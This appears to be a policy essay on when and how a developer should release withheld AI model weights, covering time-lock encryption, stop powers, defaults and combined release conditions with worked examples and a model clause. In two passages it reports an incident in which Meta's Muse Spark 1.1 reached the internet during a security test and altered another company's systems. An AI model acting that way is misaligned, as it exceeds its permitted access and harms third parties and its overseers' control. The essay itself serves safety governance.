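Cryptography can remove the need to trust a custodian, at least for a fixed date. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, set out to encrypt a message so that nobody, not even the sender, could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. The developer would lock the weights with an ordinary key, hide the key inside a puzzle and publish both. To recover the key, someone has to calculate

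**b = a^(2^t) mod n**

Here n is the product of two large secret prime numbers, a is a published starting number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver squares a, takes the remainder, squares the result and repeats this t times. Each step needs the answer to the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The person who sets the puzzle can use the primes to take a shortcut, so they must destroy the primes afterwards. At ten million squarings a second, t must be about 315 trillion for a one-year lock.

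A time-lock puzzle fixes the amount of work, so the opening date depends on how fast anyone can do it. If a new chip is three times as fast as the developer assumed, a twelve-month lock opens in four months. Rivest set a public puzzle in the 1990s that he meant to last about 35 years, but in 2019 he congratulated its first two solvers, as he recounts in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. Somebody also has to keep a computer running until the puzzle is solved. *Time-Lock Puzzles in Relation to Bitcoin* (Yu, 2018) describes a later scheme that avoids this by using the Bitcoin network as a clock.

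The larger problem is that a time lock depends only on how much computation someone has done. *Time-lock encryption* discusses a leaker who wants secret files to open if he is killed, and notes that mathematics can hardly detect an assassination. A time lock can't detect a hospital attack or a failed safety test either. Once the locked weights are public, people will have copies, so nobody can extend the delay if the model turns out to be dangerous eleven months later.

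A time lock therefore cannot enforce a catch-up or hosted-record trigger. It suits a fixed calendar period that no new evidence should change, such as one meant only to protect revenue. A developer could preserve the power to stop the release by keeping the locked file with a custodian instead of publishing it, but people would then have to trust the custodian again.

### The power to stop a release

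Someone must be able to pause the release quickly on weak evidence, but the same evidence should not be enough to delay it forever. It makes sense to have different people decide on short and longer pauses. Any one of several named parties, such as the verifier, the developer's head of safety or a national institute, could order a short pause. A panel whose members are not responsible for the model's sales and do not work for a competitor would decide on anything longer.

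Giving more people the power to stop a release leads to more false alarms. If four people each have a 5% chance of stopping a harmless release, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false stop is about 19%. That risk is tolerable when a stop lasts two weeks.

The evidence should be something that emerged after the approval or that the verifier did not have, such as a new way of removing safeguards or a severe incident. Incidents with closely related models are harder to judge. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that an outside tester's misconfiguration had let Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Five days later, Meta promised to open version 1.2. Such an incident should be enough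 for a short stop to test whether the newer model does the same, but it shouldn't justify a long stop without that test.

Renewal is how a temporary stop becomes permanent. If a panel renews a 60-day stop with probability r each time, the average total is 60/(1 − r) days. That is 300 days if it renews four times out of five, and 1,200 days, more than three years, if it renews nineteen times out of twenty. No single renewal would look unreasonable. Each one should therefore be harder to get than the last, as in this clause with illustrative numbers:

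> Any stop-holder may suspend publication once, for up to 14 days, by stating in writing what has come to light since the approval. A majority of the five-member panel may extend the stop by up to 60 days if it names a doubt and a test that could settle it. A second extension of up to 60 days requires four votes and either new evidence or proof that the test is under way. The stop ends early if the test removes the doubt. After 134 days the decision passes to the outside body named in the annex, which has 30 days to either order publication or withhold the model for one year and publish its reasons.

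The last sentence passes the case to new people because a hard limit on stops could force the release of a model that still looked dangerous, while a limit with exceptions would lead back to endless renewal. Somebody then has to defend a long refusal openly. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the stop has served its purpose, and the developer must satisfy the release condition again from the start.

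A stop also does less harm if excluded users have some access in the meantime. Thinking Machines describes hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on the provider's servers, as a stage between ordinary hosted use and open weights. It also suggests giving vetted researchers access to a model's internal workings. A developer could offer both during a stop and withdraw them if the doubt proved justified.

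### If nobody decides

The main argument for opening the weights by default when the date passes without a decision is that anyone worried about the model has to speak up before the deadline. If the default is to keep the weights closed, a developer that would rather not publish them can let the date pass and never has to give a reason. The delayed software licences open by default, and users keep their rights even if the company disappears.

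The argument for keeping the weights closed when the deciders don't respond is that their silence is not evidence of safety. They may be overwhelmed by a crisis the model caused, or an attacker may have blocked their messages. If the weights stay closed by mistake, someone can correct that the following week. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would not release models in its most capable tier as open weights, and an open default would be indefensible for such a model.

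A calculation shows what the choice depends on. Take the same illustrative losses as for the verifier's decision (20 units for opening a dangerous model, and 1 unit a year or 10 in all for keeping a harmless one closed), and suppose that the deciders are always right when they act. Suppose also that they fail to act 5% of the time under an open default, because silence has consequences, and 50% of the time under a closed one. The expected losses from silence are then:

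| Chance that the model is dangerous | Open by default | Closed, corrected after six months | Closed, never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4.75 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 3.50 |

If someone corrects the silence after six months, opening is the better default only when the chance of danger is below 20%. If silence were equally common under both defaults, that limit would fall to about 2.4%, as it did for the verifier. The case for an open default therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a deadline will make people pay attention, and a rule writer should ask whether that is true of the people involved.

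The default can also depend on which step someone missed. If the verifier has not reported, the weights should stay closed until a reserve verifier reports. If the verifier has approved the release, nobody has ordered a stop and only the company's board has not responded, the weights should open, because the board has had its chance to object. The custodian then needs a standing instruction to publish on the release date. Before publishing, it should reach at least two of the stop-holders directly to confirm that no stop order has been lost.

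## Combining the rules in a worked example

Each of the four rules ignores something important. For example, a fixed period ends on the same day regardless of what anyone has learned, and the release of a successor is not evidence that the older model is safe. A developer can cover such gaps by combining conditions, but the same conditions can give opening dates months apart depending on how the developer combines them.

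### Ways to join conditions

If any one condition is enough, the weights open when the first is met, so a developer eager to publish only has to manipulate the weakest condition. If all are required, the weights open when the last is met, and a reluctant developer can prevent release by blocking just one.

Suppose a developer has three conditions for opening a model's weights: a successor has been released, open models have matched the model, and its record while hosted is clean. The developer has a 10% chance of wrongly declaring each condition met. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly opening the weights is about 27% when any one condition suffices and 0.1% when all three are required. But if each condition also has an independent 10% chance of never being met, requiring all three creates about a 27% chance that the weights stay closed for good.

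The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a rule whose conditions must all be met. AI companies that want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security would have to open the weights of capable models at regular intervals, but only after each model had passed an outside risk assessment. The think tank complains that American releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. Its rule would only partly solve this, because a schedule that depends on an assessment gives only the earliest possible release date.

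Thinking Machines also wanted more than one condition for Inkling. It said a finding that the model did not advance dangerous capabilities was "important but not sufficient", and it asked whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

A simpler combination is a minimum delay followed by a check of one other condition. The delay prevents the weights from being opened in the first weeks, when defenders have had little time to prepare and the record of hosted use is still short.

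A ceiling can either open the weights automatically or force someone to decide. Automatic opening is risky if the evaluation is unfinished when the date arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in a proposed American framework for releasing frontier models. CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. A ceiling that forces a decision avoids this problem, as long as anyone who refuses to open the weights has to give reasons and set a new date.

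An absolute danger limit overrides all the other conditions. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk from modified copies is also acceptable. It should restrict or stage access to a yellow-zone model, and suspend the release of a red-zone model until it has re-evaluated the model. A test score alone is a poor way to set such a limit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that two equally capable models can warrant different release decisions if defenders can respond faster to one than to the other.

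### How combining conditions changes the wait

Suppose a successor takes six months on average and open models take nine to catch up. Suppose also that the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, so that an event which hasn't happened yet is equally likely on every day. The rates at which the two events occur then add up, and the average wait for the earlier one is

**1 / (1/6 + 1/9) = 3.6 months**

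*Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds rates in the same way for an attacker who has several routes to a substitute. The earlier and later waits always have the same sum as the two original waits, so the later one averages 6 + 9 − 3.6 = 11.4 months.

The delay can be much shorter or longer than these averages. If either event is enough, there is a 24% chance that the weights open within the first month, which a floor on the delay can prevent. If both are required, there is a 9% chance that the weights are still closed after two years, which a ceiling can prevent.

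Real waits are rarely independent. A new training method could give the developer a successor and soon afterwards help open models to catch up. Suppose that such a shared event comes every 18 months on average and ends both waits at once, while each wait on its own still averages six or nine months. Adding the two rates now counts the shared event twice, so its rate has to come off once:

**1 / (1/6 + 1/9 − 1/18) = 4.5 months**

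A shorter wait for one condition can also mean a longer wait for another. When a developer launches successors quickly, customers move away from the older model, and its hosted record grows more slowly. The table gives the averages for different relations between a six-month and a nine-month wait.

| Relation between the two waits | Average for the earlier | Average for the later |
|---|---|---|
| They always lengthen and shorten together | 6.0 months | 9.0 months |
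| A shared event ends both, every 18 months on average | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Independent | 3.6 months | 11.4 months |
| One is as long as possible when the other is short | 2.2 months | 12.8 months |

When the waits for the two conditions tend to be long or short together, requiring both adds less delay but also gives less protection. Requiring both also protects less when their errors occur together. A developer that used one flawed benchmark to judge both its successor and the open models could misjudge both. In the example with three conditions, if the errors always occurred together, the chance of a wrong opening would be 10% whether one condition was enough or all three were required.

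### One model under every rule

Suppose a company begins offering version 1.0 of a model as a hosted service on 1 January (day 0). It could have adopted any of the four rules in a simple form.

| Day | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Someone uses the model to break into a company's network | The count of 90 clean days starts again |
| 90 | The developer releases a stronger model | The successor rule opens the weights |
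| 122 | An open model appears to match version 1.0 | A verifier begins 42 days of checks |
| 150 | Ninety days have passed since the incident | The hosted-record rule opens the weights |
| 164 | The verifier confirms the match | The catch-up rule opens the weights |
| 181 | Six months have passed | The fixed period ends |

An open model could realistically match the withheld one on day 122, since Mozilla put the typical lag of open models at 4.4 months. The opening date under the successor rule depends on the rule's wording. If it required the new model to have been on sale for 30 days, the weights would open on day 120 instead of day 90.

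The combinations below use a floor of 120 days and a ceiling of 270.

| Combination | Opening day | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four conditions | 90 | The successor |
| Floor and a successor | 120 | The floor |
| Floor and a clean record | 150 | The record |
| Floor and a match by open models | 164 | The verifier's checks |
| All four conditions | 181 | The calendar |
| All four, with a decision forced at the ceiling | 181 | The calendar, since the ceiling is never reached |
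| Any of these, with an absolute danger limit | Unchanged | The same condition as before, if the model is below the limit |

The same events therefore lead to opening dates up to three months apart. Faster work brings the opening forward only if it speeds up the condition that sets the date. If the verifier needed 21 days instead of 42, the floor and catch-up rule would open the weights on day 143, but the rule that requires all four conditions would still open them on day 181. If a company set its floor at the full six months, every combination with a floor would open the weights on day 181, whatever the further condition.

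### When something goes wrong

Now suppose one thing changes at a time. In the table, "wrongly" means either that the condition had not really been met or that somebody already knew the model was dangerous. None of these rules has a ceiling or a danger limit.

| Rule | Successor shelved | Match was false | Incident of day 70 found on day 200 | New danger found on day 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | 181 | 181 | 181 | 181, wrongly |
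| Successor | Never | 90 | 90 | 90, before anyone knew |
| Catch-up | 164 | 164, wrongly | 164 | 164, wrongly |
| Hosted record | 150 | 150 | 150, wrongly | 150, wrongly |
| Any one of the four | 150 | 90 | 90 | 90, before anyone knew |
| All four | Never | 181, wrongly | 181 | 181, wrongly |

**The successor is shelved.** OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so this can happen to a leading company. Under both the successor rule and the rule that requires all four conditions, version 1.0 stays closed indefinitely. That is reasonable if the delay was meant to protect revenue, because version 1.0 is still the company's best product. But cancelling another model doesn't make this one more dangerous, so the wait is needless if the delay was meant to protect people. Unless the company had announced the successor, only its staff will know why the weights are late. With a ceiling, the rule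 that requires all four conditions would require a decision on day 270, 89 days after everything else was ready.

**The matching open model was tuned to the test.** Its developer trained it on questions like those in the benchmark, and it is much weaker than version 1.0 on other tasks. If the verifier used only the public benchmark, the catch-up rule opens the weights on day 164 even though the open model doesn't really match version 1.0. Requiring all four conditions delays the mistaken release by 17 days but doesn't prevent it. A verifier with unpublished tasks would probably have found the weakness before day 164. Outsiders can test the open model on new tasks at any time, but they can compare modified copies of both models only after the weights of version 1.0 are released, when nobody can undo the mistake.

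**The incident of day 70 is discovered on day 200.** A second person had used the model to break into a network, ten days after the first. The count of clean days should have restarted on day 70 and reached ninety on day 160. Under the hosted-record rule, the developer opened the weights ten days too early. Under the rule that requires all four conditions, it opened them on day 181, when nobody knew about the incident yet but the record condition had in fact been met.

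The difference of ten days shows how little a restart achieves. Even if the developer had noticed the incident immediately, it would have opened the weights on day 160, despite knowing that the model had helped with two break-ins in 70 days. If the incident had been severe enough to end eligibility, the developer would have been wrong to open the weights under the rule that requires all four, too.

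Outsiders would learn of the incident only if the victim noticed it or the developer searched its logs and reported it. A 130-day delay is not unusual, since the three delays in discovering real breaches averaged roughly four months. An incident can also become public after a product is on sale. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1's API to the public and disclosed 27 days later that the model had altered another company's systems during a test, according to the dates in Tech Policy Press.

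**A new dangerous capability appears on day 140.** Someone connects version 1.0 to a new software tool and finds that the model can now take control of factory equipment. Tse and colleagues list changes in tool use as one reason to retest a model, but none of the four rules requires the developer to act on the result. A capability found in a test is not an incident, so the clean record continues. The catch-up comparison doesn't cover the new capability if the list of capabilities was fixed on day 0. Requiring all four conditions doesn't help either, because none of them measures this danger.

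An absolute limit would keep the weights closed from day 140 until someone evaluated the model again. Under the successor rule, it would be too late to withhold them, because they would already have been public for 50 days. Tse and colleagues say that only the wider ecosystem can then respond, such as the sites that host copies and the organisations that might be attacked. If the developer's own staff made the discovery, the public might hear nothing about it before the weights came out.

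### The four rules compared

| Rule | Purpose it serves best | Ease of checking | Who controls the trigger | Main way of gaming it | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Letting users and defenders plan | Easy if time runs from first public use | Nobody, once time is running | Calling the launch a preview so that time never starts | Opening a model that the developer already knows is dangerous |
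| Successor | Protecting revenue | Fairly easy while both models are on sale | The developer | Counting a trivial update, or never naming a successor | Opening a model far more dangerous than any open one |
| Catch-up | Limiting the risk a release adds | Hard, because outsiders can't modify the withheld model | Mostly other developers | Choosing tests that hide the difference | Opening a model after a false match |
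| Hosted record | Learning how people misuse the model | Very hard without the developer's logs | The developer and its users | Monitoring poorly | Treating undetected harm as no harm |

Özcan and colleagues warn against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. A company whose policy relied only on a hosted-record rule would make that mistake. The other rules have weaknesses too, so a rule writer can start with the condition that fits the purpose of the delay and add others to cover that condition's worst failure.

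### A model clause

The following clause is for a developer that wants to wait until publishing its weights would add little risk. The numbers are illustrative.

> The developer will publish the complete weights of version 1.0, identified by the hash in the annex, 14 days after the verifier confirms in writing that these conditions hold, and not before: (a) the public has been able to use version 1.0 for at least 120 days; (b) an open model matches version 1.0 on every dangerous ability in the annex, in tests of modified copies of both on unpublished tasks; and (c) a full search of the hosted logs, finished within the past 30 days, has found no severe incident and left no suspected one unresolved. Whatever else holds, the developer may not publish while a modified copy of version 1.0 exceeds the danger limit in the annex. It must report any newly found dangerous ability to the verifier within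 seven days. Only the verifier may add abilities to the annex. If the weights are still closed on day 270, the panel has 30 days to waive condition (b) or to refuse publication for up to 180 days, after which it must decide again. A refusal must name a doubt and a test that could settle it. If the panel does not decide, the weights stay closed and the reserve panel takes over.

Under the clause, "will publish" means the developer can't let the date pass without publishing, and "not before" means it can't publish early. The hash identifies the exact files it has promised to publish. The 14 days give anyone with the power to stop the release a last chance to do so.

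The developer should base the 120-day floor on records of how long comparable fixes took to reach users. At the baseline rates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 120 days gives defenders about an even chance of a head start, if they have useful access from day 0 and adversaries can't use the hosted model. The same paper suggests recording when each release was announced, when hosted access started, when the weights were published and when each group could actually use them. The developer could use those records to check afterwards whether its floor was long enough.

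A match by open models is the main condition because it fits the purpose and other companies largely control whether it is met. The unpublished tasks guard against a false match. The clause doesn't mention a successor because releasing one is not evidence about the risk of releasing version 1.0. A developer that also wants to protect its revenue can add a successor as a condition, but it should state that reason.

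In this example, a severe incident in the hosted record blocks the release, but a clean record doesn't bring it forward. The first break-in, on day 60, did limited damage, so it would not block the release.

The danger limit overrides the other conditions because a model can meet all of them and still be too dangerous to publish. The verifier controls the list of abilities so that the developer can't use the list to speed up or block the release.

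The day-270 decision covers a model so strong that no open model matches it. Nine months is slightly longer than the longest recent estimate of the open models' lag, eight months, though future lags may differ. The panel can waive only the requirement for a matching open model, because that condition is the most likely to become unnecessary. As Thinking Machines notes, a model held back today can become less risky as its surroundings change. For example, if defenders have patched the systems it threatened, there may be little reason to wait for a competitor. Keeping the weights closed is the safer default for a model this strong, and the reserve panel prevents the developer from benefiting if the first panel fails to act.

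Under this clause, the verifier would confirm the conditions for version 1.0 on day 164, and the developer would publish the weights on day 178. Shelving the successor would not affect the release. If the match turned out to be false, the weights would stay closed until another open model caught up or the panel decided. The danger found on day 140 would stop the release.

Unless the log search found the day 70 incident, the weights would still be public 22 days before anyone knew about it. If incidents take four months to discover on average, this one has about a 59% chance of being discovered by the release on day 178. Raising the floor to 270 days would increase that chance to about 83% but delay the release by about three and a half months, to day 284. Regular log searches that cut the average discovery time to one month would increase the chance to 97% without changing the release date.
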